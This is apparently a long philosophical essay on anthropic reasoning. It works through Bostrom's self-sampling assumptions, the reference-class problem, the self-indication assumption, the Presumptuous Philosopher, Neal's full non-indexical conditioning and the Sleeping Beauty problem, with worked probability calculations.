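You divide each world's prior probability equally among the moments in that world that belong to the reference class. Then you take only the moments that have your evidence and calculate what fraction of their combined probability belongs to moments of which h is true.

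With one universal class, the person who sees a black beard has a moment on heads with a share of (1/2)/2 = 1/4 and a moment on tails with a share of (1/2)/4 = 1/8. Their sum γ is 3/8, so the probability of heads is (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3. With separate classes, each moment has a share of (1/2)/1 = 1/2, so γ is 1 and the probability of heads is 1/2.

The denominator in the 2005 version uses the reference class of the person doing the reasoning, whereas the examples in the 2002 book use the class of each moment in the sum. The two versions agree if everyone who has your evidence is in your class.

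Bostrom says that leaving out the division would be equivalent to accepting SIA. Each of the two dark moments on tails would then carry the full prior probability of 1/2, as would the single dark moment on heads, so people in the dark would be 2/3 confident of tails. He adds that, for purposes of self-location, moments outside the reference class have the same status as rocks.

*Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning* (Palonen, 2008) argues that the equation can produce probabilities greater than 1. In its example, heads creates two observers with black beards and two with red ones, tails creates ten with black beards, and all observers are in one reference class. Palonen calculates that a black-bearded observer should have a credence of 2/7 in tails, which implies a probability of 7/4 for having a black beard. But this calculation includes one term for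 each world, while the equation requires one for each observer-moment. The two black-bearded observers on heads have shares of 1/8 each, for a total of 1/4, and the ten on tails have shares of 1/20 each, for a total of 1/2. The credence in tails should therefore be 2/3 and the probability of a black beard 3/4, so there is no inconsistency.

Infinite worlds are a more serious difficulty because the denominator is infinite. Bostrom suggests counting the moments within some distance of you and seeing what the proportions approach as the distance grows. This works for worlds that are much the same everywhere, but it can fail even for a single observer. He imagines someone who observes *a* for one day, *b* for two days, *a* for four days, *b* for eight days, and so on. The proportion of days spent on *a* keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever. Bostrom sees no obvious answer to how confident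 a person in such a world should be of observing *a*.

### Why the class cannot be minimal

The separate classes in the Incubator suggest a general rule, which is to use the minimal reference class. This class contains all and only the moments that are subjectively indistinguishable from your present one. Two moments are subjectively indistinguishable if a person at either of them could not tell which of the two it was. A person with a pain in the toe can tell that she is not at the moment with a pain in the finger, but people whose brains are in the same state cannot tell their moments apart. Bostrom grants that this definition is neat and free of arbitrary choices. It also gives the person with the black beard a credence of 1/2, even if we add an irrelevant detail such as a toe that may or may not hurt.

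He rejects it because it makes too much evidence worthless. Suppose that world w contains n moments at which somebody has exactly your evidence. With the minimal class, these n moments are the only members of your class in w. Each has a share of P(w)/n, and the shares add up to P(w) whatever n is. Every world with at least one such moment therefore keeps its prior weight, and your evidence only eliminates worlds that have none. In a universe so large that every observation occurs somewhere, no observation could favour one theory over another, which is the problem SSA was meant to solve.

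Bostrom's story of Blackbeards and Whitebeards shows the same fault on a small scale. The version in Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, has three rooms with one person in each. If a fair coin lands heads, two of the people have black beards and one has a white beard. If it lands tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You look in the mirror and see a black beard. Two thirds of the observers would see that on heads and one third on tails, so with all three people in one class,

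P(heads | black) = (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

With the minimal class, the people with black beards form a class of their own. If the coin lands heads, there are two of them, and each gets a 1/4 share of the probability. If it lands tails, there is one, who gets a 1/2 share. Seeing your black beard in the mirror therefore leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

A defender of the minimal class can say that 1/2 is reasonable because somebody was going to see a black beard either way. Bostrom objects mainly by analogy with cosmology. He argues that if seeing your beard gives you no evidence about the coin, then astronomers' readings give them no evidence about the temperature of the universe. This is a serious objection, but the example does not show that we need a wider class. One could instead keep the minimal class and adopt SIA, which also gives 2/3 because twice as many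 people could be you if the coin lands heads. Some followers of EDT also keep the minimal class, for reasons related to how they make decisions.

If one keeps SSSA, the reference class only has to be slightly wider than the minimal one, as Bostrom points out in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the next chapter of his book. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that your class contains everyone whose experience is just like yours, except that their instruments seem to show 2.6, 2.7 or 2.8 kelvin. If the true temperature is 2.7, nearly all of them see 2.7 because their instruments work. If it is 3.1, they are all suffering from illusions or living in freak surroundings, and perhaps a third of them see 2.7. Your reading of 2.7 therefore favours 2.7 over 3.1 as the true temperature by about three to one. Bostrom notes that random experiences would also vary in many other ways, which makes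 the real effect much larger.

### Who decides what belongs in the class?

Bostrom argues that the reference class must be a little wider than the minimal one and, for anyone who rejects the serpent's reasoning, narrower than the universal one. He suspects that no rule determines a single correct class between these limits and that the choice will remain partly subjective. He compares this to ordinary prior probabilities, about which rational people can also disagree.

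On this view, you can judge an argument by how much it depends on the choice of reference class. The inference about the temperature of the universe works with almost any class. The serpent's argument works only if the class includes both Adam and Eve and people who live centuries later and know very different things, so we can reasonably find it unconvincing.

*The Noonday Argument* (2021) uses this test against Bostrom by pointing out that solipsism passes it. If you are the only observer, you were certain to find yourself being you, but if there are a hundred billion humans, the probability was one in a hundred billion. SSA therefore favours the hypothesis that nobody else exists, whether the reference class contains all possible observers, all vertebrates or only the humans alive now. SSSA gives even more support to the hypothesis that only the present moment exists, because a life of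 eighty years contains about 25 million such moments if it takes 100 seconds to notice that you exist.

According to *The Noonday Argument*, only a class close to the minimal one avoids this result, and with such a class arguments from typicality generally lose their force. But Bostrom's point about slightly wider classes suggests an exception. A class that contains only near-duplicates of your present experience gives solipsism little support, because very few other people are having nearly your experience, and it still lets astronomers learn from their instruments. Bostrom can accept that the Doomsday argument would fail with so narrow a class.

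Some critics prefer an all-inclusive reference class. Don Page, in *Typicality Defended*, argues for the universal class of all conscious perceptions. Jacques Mallah, a member of the Everything list, also saw no theoretical justification for leaving out any observer-moments. Standish (2000), in *Re*, replied to Mallah that the list's two opposing camps were both using SSSA. One camp sampled from all the moments of a person's life, and the other from the moments that could come immediately after the present one. Standish thought they were answering different questions. That may be true of their dispute, but the general problem of choosing a class remains, because Bostrom's example of the people who know about DNA showed that two classes can give different answers to the same question.

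Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, wants the reference class to include every form of consciousness. Pereira finds separate classes for different times contrived, and warns that one could go on to give every conscious thought its own class, which would make all anthropic reasoning useless. Bostrom's lower limit rules out that extreme. Pereira's own alternative has consequences that many people will find as hard to accept as the serpent's. For example, it implies that superintelligent AI is unlikely to proliferate, because our minds would then be improbably poor examples of consciousness.

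The charge that Bostrom chooses his reference classes to fit the answers he wants is harder to dismiss. Palonen calls the method "somewhat ad-hoc" because it grew out of examples and attempts to repair paradoxes. In the Incubator, Bostrom puts people in different classes because they have different information about the coin. In Blackbeards and Whitebeards, people with different beards also have different information about the coin, yet he has to put them in the same class to get 2/3.

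Grouping people by whether they know how the coin fell doesn't explain the difference. The white-bearded person in the Incubator knows, and nobody in the other story does, but the people in the Incubator's dark hour don't know either, so they would belong with the person who sees a black beard. He would then be at one of two moments in his class if the coin fell heads and one of three if it fell tails, and his credence in heads would be (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5. To get both 1/2 and 2/3, we could group together the people who know the color of their beards but not the result of the coin. This rule is consistent, but there is little reason to adopt it other than that it gives those two answers.

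Bostrom sketches a possible independent reason. Perhaps you should follow the rule that maximises the expected fraction of correct answers among all the observer-moments that apply it. The people in Blackbeards and Whitebeards all apply a rule to the same uncertainty, but the descendants of Adam and Eve do not, because they already know that Eve had a child. He sees two obstacles. First, it is notoriously hard to say when two people are following the same rule. Second, calculating the expected fraction requires credences, which depend on the rule, so the test might only eliminate rules that fail by their own standards.

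Others doubt that there is a correct reference class to discover. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* holds that a choice of class "has no connection to factual beliefs" and reflects at most an ethical judgement. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, attributes the problem to the lack of a selection process, and finds the same problem in a story without copies or amnesia. Suppose you wake up holding a green ball. You know that there is one group of three green balls and another of five thousand, but not how you came to have yours. Nothing in the story specifies that the ball was drawn at random from all 5,003, although it is natural to treat it that way. If somebody had drawn it from an urn, you could determine the reference class by checking which balls were in the urn, but anthropic problems have no urn to check.

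Bostrom's comparison with ordinary priors only partly answers these complaints. People who begin with an unusual prior about a coin cannot later replace it, since conditioning determines what they must think after each discovery. But a person with separate reference classes for different moments can change classes when the lights come on. This change, rather than an odd starting point, lets the bookmaker take 17 cents from the person with the black beard.

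## The self-indication assumption, over observers and over moments

SSA and SSSA need a reference class, and nobody has found a convincing way to choose one. Under SIA the choice hardly matters, and SIA avoids the alarming conclusions about Doomsday and Adam's deer. But it also makes people extremely confident in any theory that implies there are enough observers they could be.

### Two rules with one name

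Writers use the name "self-indication assumption" for two different rules. Bostrom gave it to a principle about worlds, which says that your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply many observers. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković make the strength of this evidence proportional to the number of observers. A world w with ordinary probability P(w) and N(w) observers gets the weight P(w) × N(w).

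This principle does not tell you which observer you are, so people who accept it usually add SSA. Later writers use "SIA" for a single rule that combines the two, under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, each weighted by the probability of their world. From here on, SIA means this combined rule.

The two approaches give the same answers. Bostrom's principle multiplies the weight of w by N(w), and SSA then divides the result equally among the N(w) observers. Each observer gets a weight of P(w) × N(w) / N(w) = P(w), just as under the one-step rule. Each observer's probability is this weight divided by the total weight, Σ P(w) × N(w), which is the expected number of observers. In the Incubator the total is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, so each of the three centres has a probability of ½ / 1.5 = 1/3.

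Now suppose you learn something about yourself that is true of n(w) observers in world w. Your credence in w becomes proportional to

P(w) × N(w) × n(w)/N(w) = P(w) × n(w).

Only N(w) depended on the reference class, and it has cancelled. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Radford Neal points out that this works with any class that includes everyone who could have your evidence. For example, counting the ten chimpanzees outside the Incubator changed the SSA answer for a person in room 1. Under SIA, her credence in heads is 1/2 whether or not they count, because exactly one person is in room 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, thinks this is right, because you should not have to study the minds of chimpanzees when you already know that you are not one.

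SIA therefore does not favour every theory that implies more observers. Neal considers the theory that bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans, so Bostrom's principle multiplies the theory's odds by roughly that factor. But the theory also makes it about 10²¹ times less probable that you would be human, so the two factors cancel. SSA without Bostrom's principle would divide the odds by about 10²¹.

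### Were you bound to exist?

The case for SIA depends on whether you might not have existed. Olum compares two experiments, each with a large pool of volunteers in separate waiting rooms. In the first, the experimenter tosses a fair coin and picks volunteers at random, ten on heads and a thousand on tails. If she picks you, you should be about 99% confident of tails, because tails made you a hundred times more likely to be picked. In the second, she has promised to include you however the coin lands, and fills the other places from the pool, so being included is no evidence about the toss.

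Imagine that God tosses the coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails. Olum argues that this is like the first experiment, because everybody who is created can reason in the same way. In the second experiment, you have a guarantee that most of the other participants lack. For creation to be like that, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin landed, but would create most of the others only on tails.

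Bostrom rejects the idea that you came from a pool of possible people. He agrees that SIA would be correct if a messenger had chosen one possible observer at random and then checked whether that observer existed. But someone waiting for the messenger could learn that the observer does not exist, whereas you could never have discovered that you do not exist. In his view, only actual observers regard themselves as samples, so your existence counts against theories on which there would probably be no observers, but does not favour theories with many observers over theories with few.

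Suppose that Olum's experimenter puts all the volunteers to sleep and wakes only those she picks. Those who wake should still favour tails, even though the others never find out that she passed them over. So it can be right to favour tails even when nobody could have received the bad news. However, the volunteers could assign a probability to being picked before they fell asleep. People whom God creates had no such opportunity, and the disagreement is about whether they should reason as if they had.

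Olum also objects to a sudden jump in SSA's answers. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces N. If N is zero, anyone who exists can be certain of tails. If N is one or more, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. SIA gives heads a probability of N/(N + 10 billion), which rises gradually from zero as N grows. This argument is weaker, because a defender of SSA can say that the relevant evidence is the existence of at least one observer, and that does change suddenly when N goes from zero to one.

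### Counting people and counting moments

Like SSA, SIA can apply to whole observers or to observer-moments. Strong SIA treats your present moment as a random draw from all possible moments, each weighted by the probability of its world. It gives a different answer from the other three rules in the following example. If a coin lands heads, a machine makes one person who lives for ten hours. If it lands tails, the machine makes two people who live for one hour each. Everyone it makes knows this setup, but it is dark and they cannot tell how long they have been alive. If each hour is one moment, heads gives one observer and ten moments, while tails gives two observers and two moments.

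| Rule | Credence in tails at first | After learning "this is my first hour" |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSSA, universal class | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| SIA | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Strong SIA | 1/6 | 2/3 |

At first, SSA and SSSA both leave the probability of tails at 1/2, since they only divide each world's probability among its observers or moments. SIA raises it to 2/3, because two of the three possible people live on tails. Strong SIA lowers it to 1/6, because only two of the twelve possible moments are on tails. Strong SIA favours the world with fewer people because that world contains more hours of life.

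Learning that this is your first hour changes the probability of tails under SSSA and strong SIA, but not under SSA or SIA, because every observer lives through a first hour. Under SSSA, a random moment has a 1/10 chance of being a first hour on heads and is certain to be one on tails. This multiplies the odds of tails by ten, which gives a probability of 10/11. Under strong SIA, the news eliminates nine of the ten moments on heads, leaving one moment on heads and two on tails.

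The two forms of SIA now agree because everybody has exactly one first hour, so counting first hours is the same as counting people. More generally, they agree when each possible observer has just one moment with your present evidence. This is usually true, because people have clocks and memories. It fails in Sleeping Beauty, where Beauty has two moments that she cannot tell apart if the coin lands tails.

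Mixing the two ways of counting is a mistake. Someone could start with SIA's credence of 2/3 in tails, divide each person's share evenly among the hours of their life, and then condition on its being the first hour. The share for heads would fall to 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/30 and the share for tails would stay at 2/3, so the credence in tails would rise to 20/21. This method counts the extra people on tails, but it lowers the credence in heads for the longer life without first raising it for the extra moments.

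### How SIA cancels Doomsday

In the Doomsday argument, your birth rank favours a total of 200 billion humans over 200 trillion by a factor of a thousand. Bostrom's principle favours the larger total by the same factor, because it means a thousand times as many people. If the two totals start out equally probable, your existence raises the probability of the larger one to 1000/1001, and your birth rank then lowers it to 1/2. The one-step rule gives 1/2 directly, because exactly one person has your birth rank whichever total is correct.

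The physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks first used this idea against the Doomsday argument in 1992. According to Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few*, Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact. The same idea also works for Bostrom's other stories. There are two first humans whether or not Eve has a child, so Adam has no special reason to expect a wounded deer. Quantum Joe should likewise accept the physical chance of a zero.

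Bostrom accepts the arithmetic but says the cancellation begs the question if it is the only reason to believe SIA. He also notes that the second shift doesn't happen when people don't know their birth rank. If there are alien civilisations, we don't know our rank among all observers, so a bias towards crowded universes remains.

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, replies that one can run the Doomsday argument without knowing one's rank even approximately, and takes this to support the refutation based on SIA. In an example of such an argument from Neal, you know no archaeology, but you know that you are one of the roughly one billion people born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first Moon landing. Under SSA, belonging to a group of known size favours a small total number of people, just as knowing your rank would. Bostrom and Ćirković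 disagree with Monton. The dispute matters little for the cosmic case, where a larger universe would also contain more groups like ours.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment about this bias. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two equally plausible candidates, T1 and T2, and a simple experiment will decide between them. Both theories imply a finite universe, but T1 implies a trillion trillion observers and T2 implies a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes T2 a trillion times more probable than T1.

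Under SIA she is right, as long as the extra observers include a trillion times as many people with her evidence. Bostrom thinks it absurd that she could reach this conclusion without looking at the universe. She would also stay confident after almost any experiment. If a test with a one-in-a-million chance of error favoured T1, she would still think T2 a million times more probable.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories are equally probable beforehand. If physicists agreed on a single theory that implied many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, everyone would expect to be in one of the large ones. Olum treats rival theories the same way, because he gives possible observers the same status as actual ones.

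He also suggests that the theories might not start out equally probable. Suppose a stranger promises to give you $10 tomorrow if you give him a dollar today. You refuse, and would still refuse if he promised $10 million. If you are maximising your expected winnings, your confidence in him must fall at least as fast as his offer rises. Perhaps a theory should likewise lose prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it implies. T2 would then start out a trillion times less probable than T1, and SIA would make them equally probable.

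Bostrom and Ćirković give several reasons to reject this prior. Scientists prefer simple theories, but a simple theory can imply a huge amount of matter. Cosmologists readily believe in enormous universes. The theories in the story are also equally plausible by stipulation. In a sequel, two new theories, T3 and T4, agree about the size of the universe, but observers are a trillion times more densely spread if T4 is true. A penalty on size would apply equally to both, so SIA still favours T4 by a trillion to one.

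Penalising theories for their number of observers instead would undo Bostrom's principle completely, because dividing P(w) by N(w) and then multiplying by N(w) leaves P(w). Combined with SSA, the penalty would also bring back the Doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković are right that no such penalty can rescue SIA while preserving what made it attractive, but their argument does not show that the philosopher is wrong.

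One can argue for accepting her conclusion, because it follows from the same reasoning that gives tails a probability of 2/3 in the Incubator, with a trillion people in place of two. Bostrom sees no relevant difference between the cases and concludes that SIA is wrong about both. Someone who finds 2/3 convincing can instead conclude that SIA is right about both, and accept one unwelcome result to keep a simple rule without reference classes.

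The story also makes her look more dogmatic than a sensible supporter of SIA would be, since nobody should be certain of SIA. Suppose she is 90% confident in SIA and would consider the theories equally probable if it were false. The simplest way of combining these views gives her a credence of about 95% in T2. A reliable experiment that favoured T1 would then mainly make her doubt SIA.

### Density and size

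Neal defends the philosopher in the sequel but is less sure about the original story. He uses the astronomer L. S. Marochnik's theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy, where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. Suppose that this region contains a tenth of the stars, that a rival theory says such planets form everywhere, and that the two theories otherwise seem equally plausible. SIA then makes Marochnik's theory a tenth as probable as its rival, because Marochnik's theory implies a tenth as many people like us.

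To test this, Neal imagines that about a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star. Those in the Sun discover that their star has an inhabited planet. Marochnik's theory makes this ten times less likely for a randomly placed star than the rival theory does, so they consider his theory ten times less probable. We share all their evidence, and SIA gives us the same odds. SSA, with a reference class of planet-dwellers, leaves us at even odds, so we would disagree with the star-beings for no apparent reason.

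Astronomers then find that the Sun lies in Marochnik's special region, which multiplies the odds of his theory by ten. The star-beings return to even odds, and so does anyone who uses SIA. Leslie thought this counted against SIA, because a theory that correctly predicted the Sun's position should end up more probable than its rival. Neal compares Marochnik's theory to the theory that a certain fish lives only in acidic lakes. If you find the fish in an acidic lake, you learn nothing about whether it also lives in non-acidic ones.

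A defender of SSA can restore agreement by putting planet-dwellers and star-beings in the same reference class. But the star-beings must then favour Marochnik's theory by ten to one before they discover us, merely because it makes beings like them a larger fraction of all observers. If each star held trillions of them, this effect would vanish and our own conclusions would change too. It is hard to see why the number of star-beings should so strongly affect the credibility of a theory about planets.

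This argument is good when theories disagree about density, but it does not help when they disagree about the size of the universe, because a larger universe would also contain more stars and star-beings. Neal admits that trillion-to-one odds seem unreasonable in that case, but he doubts that this refutes SIA, since we have no sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to different sizes.

### Presumption under SSA

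A small change to the story makes SSA equally presumptuous. *Another presumptuous philosopher* (Häggström, 2022) describes a version in which humanity knows that it is alone in the universe and has removed every risk of early extinction. There will be a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true and a trillion trillion trillion if T2 is true, because the world lasts longer under T2. A philosopher who believes SSA announces that T1 is a trillion times more probable, because if T2 were true we would be living extraordinarily early. A philosopher who believes SIA would agree with the physicists here, as one who believes SSA would in the original story.

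The stories differ in what the physicists know about their position. Bostrom's physicists don't know where they come among all observers, so SIA shifts the odds a lot and SSA doesn't shift them at all. Häggström's physicists do know, so on either theory exactly one person could be in each physicist's position, and SIA doesn't change the odds.

The same reasoning applies outside cosmology. Neal imagines someone in a Himalayan village of about a hundred people, which visitors say is the highest in the world. As far as she knows, the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. Under SSA, she should favour the smaller figure by about a thousand to one, because in a world of billions she would have been less likely to live in the highest village.

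Häggström concludes that the two stories cancel out as arguments for either rule. This is fair if SSA uses the universal reference class. Bostrom could reply, as he does to the Doomsday argument, that people in the distant future belong to a different class, but he would need a reason for drawing the line there. The mistakes SSA leads to also seem harder to accept in some ways, because it makes Quantum Joe confident about a random digit his device has not yet produced, while Bostrom's philosopher draws a conclusion about how the universe already is.

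### When the expected number of observers is infinite

Applying SIA involves dividing by the expected number of observers, so that number must be finite. If you consider a finite universe and an infinite one with infinitely many observers equally probable, SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite. Bostrom objects that whether the universe is infinite is an open scientific question, which no one can settle by noticing that they exist. The certainty is also of little use, because SIA cannot compare two theories if both imply that infinitely many people have your evidence.

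SIA fails whenever the expected number of observers is infinite, which can happen even if every possible universe is finite. Suppose there are 2 observers with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of observers, which gives every possibility a weight of 1. There are infinitely many possibilities, so the weights have no finite total and cannot be turned into probabilities. SSA still works in this case because it leaves the original probabilities of the worlds unchanged, but it fails when a world contains infinitely many observers.

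Knowing more about yourself helps only if it makes the expected number of people with your evidence finite. Another possible remedy is to count only observers whose signals could someday reach us. Ćirković argues that SIA would then favour universes without an event horizon, a boundary beyond which signals can never reach us. But astronomical observations since 1998 have indicated that our universe has one. A prior that gave much less probability to large universes would also keep the expected number finite, but it would need its own justification.

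### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal thinks that SIA usually gives the right answers, but that neither random draws nor possible people explain why. In his alternative, full non-indexical conditioning, you condition on the fact that somebody exists with exactly your memories, down to the most trivial detail. You do not use the further information that this person is you.

He illustrates the rule with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. You are one of them. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects rises from 5% to 6.9%. This seems wrong, because you were bound to get some sequence, and which one you got should not change your estimate of how many other subjects there are.

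The calculation changes when you include your age, your taste in music, your opinion of rice pudding and all your other memories. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given subject has all of these and gets your sequence. With n subjects, the probability that somebody does is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε.

The probability of n subjects is now n/210, since the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210. For 20 subjects, this is about 9.5%. The particular sequence no longer matters, and each additional subject counts equally, as under SIA.

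Neal's rule therefore agrees with SIA as long as a second person with your memories is very unlikely. It also gives the same answer as SIA to the Doomsday argument, because somebody with your memories, including your knowledge of your birth rank, is equally likely to exist whatever happens to humanity later. The rule doesn't need a reference class, and it handles the intelligent bacteria in one step, because their intelligence has no effect on whether anyone has your memories.

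It also limits the preference for a crowded galaxy. You remember never having met aliens, though they could have colonised Earth before humans evolved. Let p be the probability that someone with your memories would arise here without interference, and suppose that the expected number of interfering species is kp, because the conditions that favour us also favour them. In Neal's simplified model, the probability that such a person exists is p × e^(−kp). This is greatest when kp = 1, so beyond that point a higher density of intelligent life counts against a theory. Applying SIA to the same evidence gives the same limit.

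Full non-indexical conditioning has trouble with exact copies. Suppose the two people in the Incubator have identical memories. Somebody with those memories exists whether the Incubator's coin lands heads or tails, so full non-indexical conditioning leaves tails at 1/2, while SIA gives 2/3. Now suppose each person tosses a fair coin of their own, and yours lands heads. The probability that somebody sees heads is 1/2 if there is one person and 3/4 if there are two, so your credence that the Incubator's coin landed tails rises to 3/5. It would have risen by the same amount if your own coin had landed tails, so you could have predicted the change before the toss. Neal found the same kind of fault in the less detailed calculation about the experiment.

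He replies that such perfect duplicates are unrealistic, because real people and real awakenings differ in countless small ways. For example, a fly may crawl up the wall on one day and down it on the next. This defence is reasonable for human beings, but less convincing as a general rule for agents that can have exact copies.

The main weakness of full non-indexical conditioning appears in very large universes. Once nε is large, somebody with your memories is almost certain to exist on every theory, so conditioning on that fact changes nothing and observations can no longer favour one theory over another. The minimal reference class has the same defect. The two rules always give worlds the same probabilities, because both only eliminate the worlds where nobody has your exact evidence.

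Neal estimates how large the universe would have to be for this to happen. If each of the 100 billion neurons in a human brain stores just one bit, the number of possible sets of memories has about 30 billion digits. By a generous estimate, the observable universe has room for about 10⁴² observers in its whole history, so a duplicate of you is practically impossible there. But many theories of inflation, the rapid early expansion of space, imply an infinite universe that contains every possible observer infinitely many times. Neal recommends ignoring this for now, because he doubts that the difference between an unimaginably vast universe and an infinite one could matter to questions about our own neighbourhood. That may be sensible for everyday reasoning, but under his rule the difference determines whether observations are evidence at all.

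## What Sleeping Beauty shows about the principles

Applied to whole people, SSA and SIA both give heads a probability of 1/2, because tails adds an awakening without adding a person. Neither rule gives a probability that it is Monday, since Beauty is the same person on both days. Armstrong gets the answers often attributed to the rules, halfer for SSA and thirder for SIA, by treating the Monday and Tuesday awakenings as two copies of Beauty, which in effect applies the strong versions of the rules.

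*Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2007) describes a variant in which this matters. Beauty wakes only on Monday. If the coin lands tails, the researchers create another person on Tuesday whose apparent memories and experiences match Beauty's on Monday. SIA applied to people gives heads a probability of 1/3 here and 1/2 in the original story, although waking up feels the same in both. Strong SIA gives 1/3 in both. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton accept 1/3 when both awakenings are Beauty's, but Bostrom expects them to resist it when the second is somebody else's, the opposite of the pattern for SIA applied to people.

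### Which awakenings count

If each awakening counts as one moment, strong SIA weights each of the three possible awakenings by the prior probability of its world, 1/2. These weights sum to 3/2, so each awakening gets probability 1/3, and Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3. If she learns that it is Monday, she can rule out one of the two tails awakenings, and her credence in heads rises to 1/2.

SSSA needs a reference class before it can assign probabilities. If the class contains only the awakenings in the experiment, the heads awakening has probability 1/2 and each tails awakening has probability 1/4. Beauty's credence in heads is therefore 1/2 when she wakes, and learning that it is Monday raises it to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

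But Beauty was also awake on Sunday, and she will presumably wake up on many days after the experiment. Let the class include N of these other moments, the same number on heads as on tails. The chance that a random moment is an awakening in the experiment is then 1/(N+1) on heads and 2/(N+2) on tails. When she wakes in the experiment,

P(heads) = [1/(N+1)] / [1/(N+1) + 2/(N+2)] = (N+2)/(3N+4).

Once she learns that it is Monday, only one awakening remains in each world, and her credence becomes (N+2)/(2N+3).

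| Rule | Heads on waking | Heads on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| SSSA, N = 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSSA, N = 1 | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| SSSA, N = 98 | about 0.336 | about 0.503 |
| Strong SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

As N grows, SSSA approaches strong SIA in both columns. For someone with many other moments, being in the experiment is nearly twice as probable on tails, which is evidence for tails. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* reaches the same limit by adding other people's awakenings, and concludes that random sampling without SIA gives 1/2 only if the reference class is narrow.

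Widening the reference class even slightly also gives an odd result. Suppose that N = 1 and the extra moment is on Sunday, before the toss. By the same calculation, Beauty should already be 3/5 confident on Sunday that the coin will land heads, for much the same reason that Adam expected a wounded deer. A halfer who relies on SSSA must therefore exclude even Sunday from the class. Bostrom's separate reference classes permit this, since a person who knows that it is Sunday has different information. The answer of 1/2 therefore depends on the choice of class as well as on the fairness of the coin.

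### Elga's argument and Lewis's reply

Elga argues for 1/3 without mentioning reference classes. His argument has two steps, one about tails and one about Monday.

Suppose Beauty wakes and then learns that the coin landed tails. She should then think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, by Elga's restricted principle of indifference. Elga also assumes that her credence after learning something should match her earlier credence conditional on it. So even before she learns the result, she should think the two tails awakenings equally likely.

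For the Monday step, Elga points out that the researchers could toss the coin after Monday's awakening, since the result affects only Tuesday. He holds that the timing should not change Beauty's credence. Suppose they toss it on Monday night, and she learns during the day that it is Monday. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Monday. This makes all three awakenings equally probable, so heads has a probability of 1/3.

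This differs from spreading credence evenly over the three awakenings. If the coin had a 1/4 chance of landing heads, the Monday step would make heads-and-Monday a third as probable as tails-and-Monday. The credence in heads would then be 1/7, as *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* calculates.

Elga accepts the surprising consequence that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, even though she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday. She does not expect to learn anything in the meantime that rules out a possible world, and the researchers do not give her the drug until after Monday's awakening. Her credences violate Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says roughly that if you are certain what you will rationally believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. Elga explains the change by arguing that when Beauty wakes, what day it is becomes relevant to how the coin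 landed. She then gives heads a credence of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Weighting these by her credences in the two days gives 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

In his 2001 reply, David Lewis accepted the tails step and the use of conditioning, but he started from Sunday instead of Monday. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and Lewis argued that only new relevant evidence should change it. Waking up provides none, because she already knew that she would wake. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, and each tails awakening gets 1/4. Conditioning on its being Monday then raises her credence in heads to 2/3. Lewis rejected the Monday step because he thought that learning it is Monday gives Beauty evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it, and that the Principal Principle allows an exception for such evidence.

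Bostrom finds an unsupported premise on each side. Elga's Monday step assumes that Beauty's information still allows her to set her credence equal to the coin's known chance, which Lewis denies. The Reflection Principle can't settle the matter, because it doesn't apply to people who may have lost their memories. Lewis treats the news that it is Monday as relevant evidence about where Beauty is in time. But waking also gives her evidence of this kind, since she now knows that it is Monday or Tuesday rather than Sunday. Lewis gives no reason for counting one discovery and ignoring the other. Beauty knew that she would wake, but it doesn't follow that she learns nothing relevant when she does, as Lewis claims.

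Bostrom then changes the case so that Beauty wakes on a million further days if the coin lands tails. Elga's reasoning implies that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/1,000,002, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Lewis's reasoning implies that it should be 1/2 on waking and 1,000,001/1,000,002 once she learns that it is Monday.

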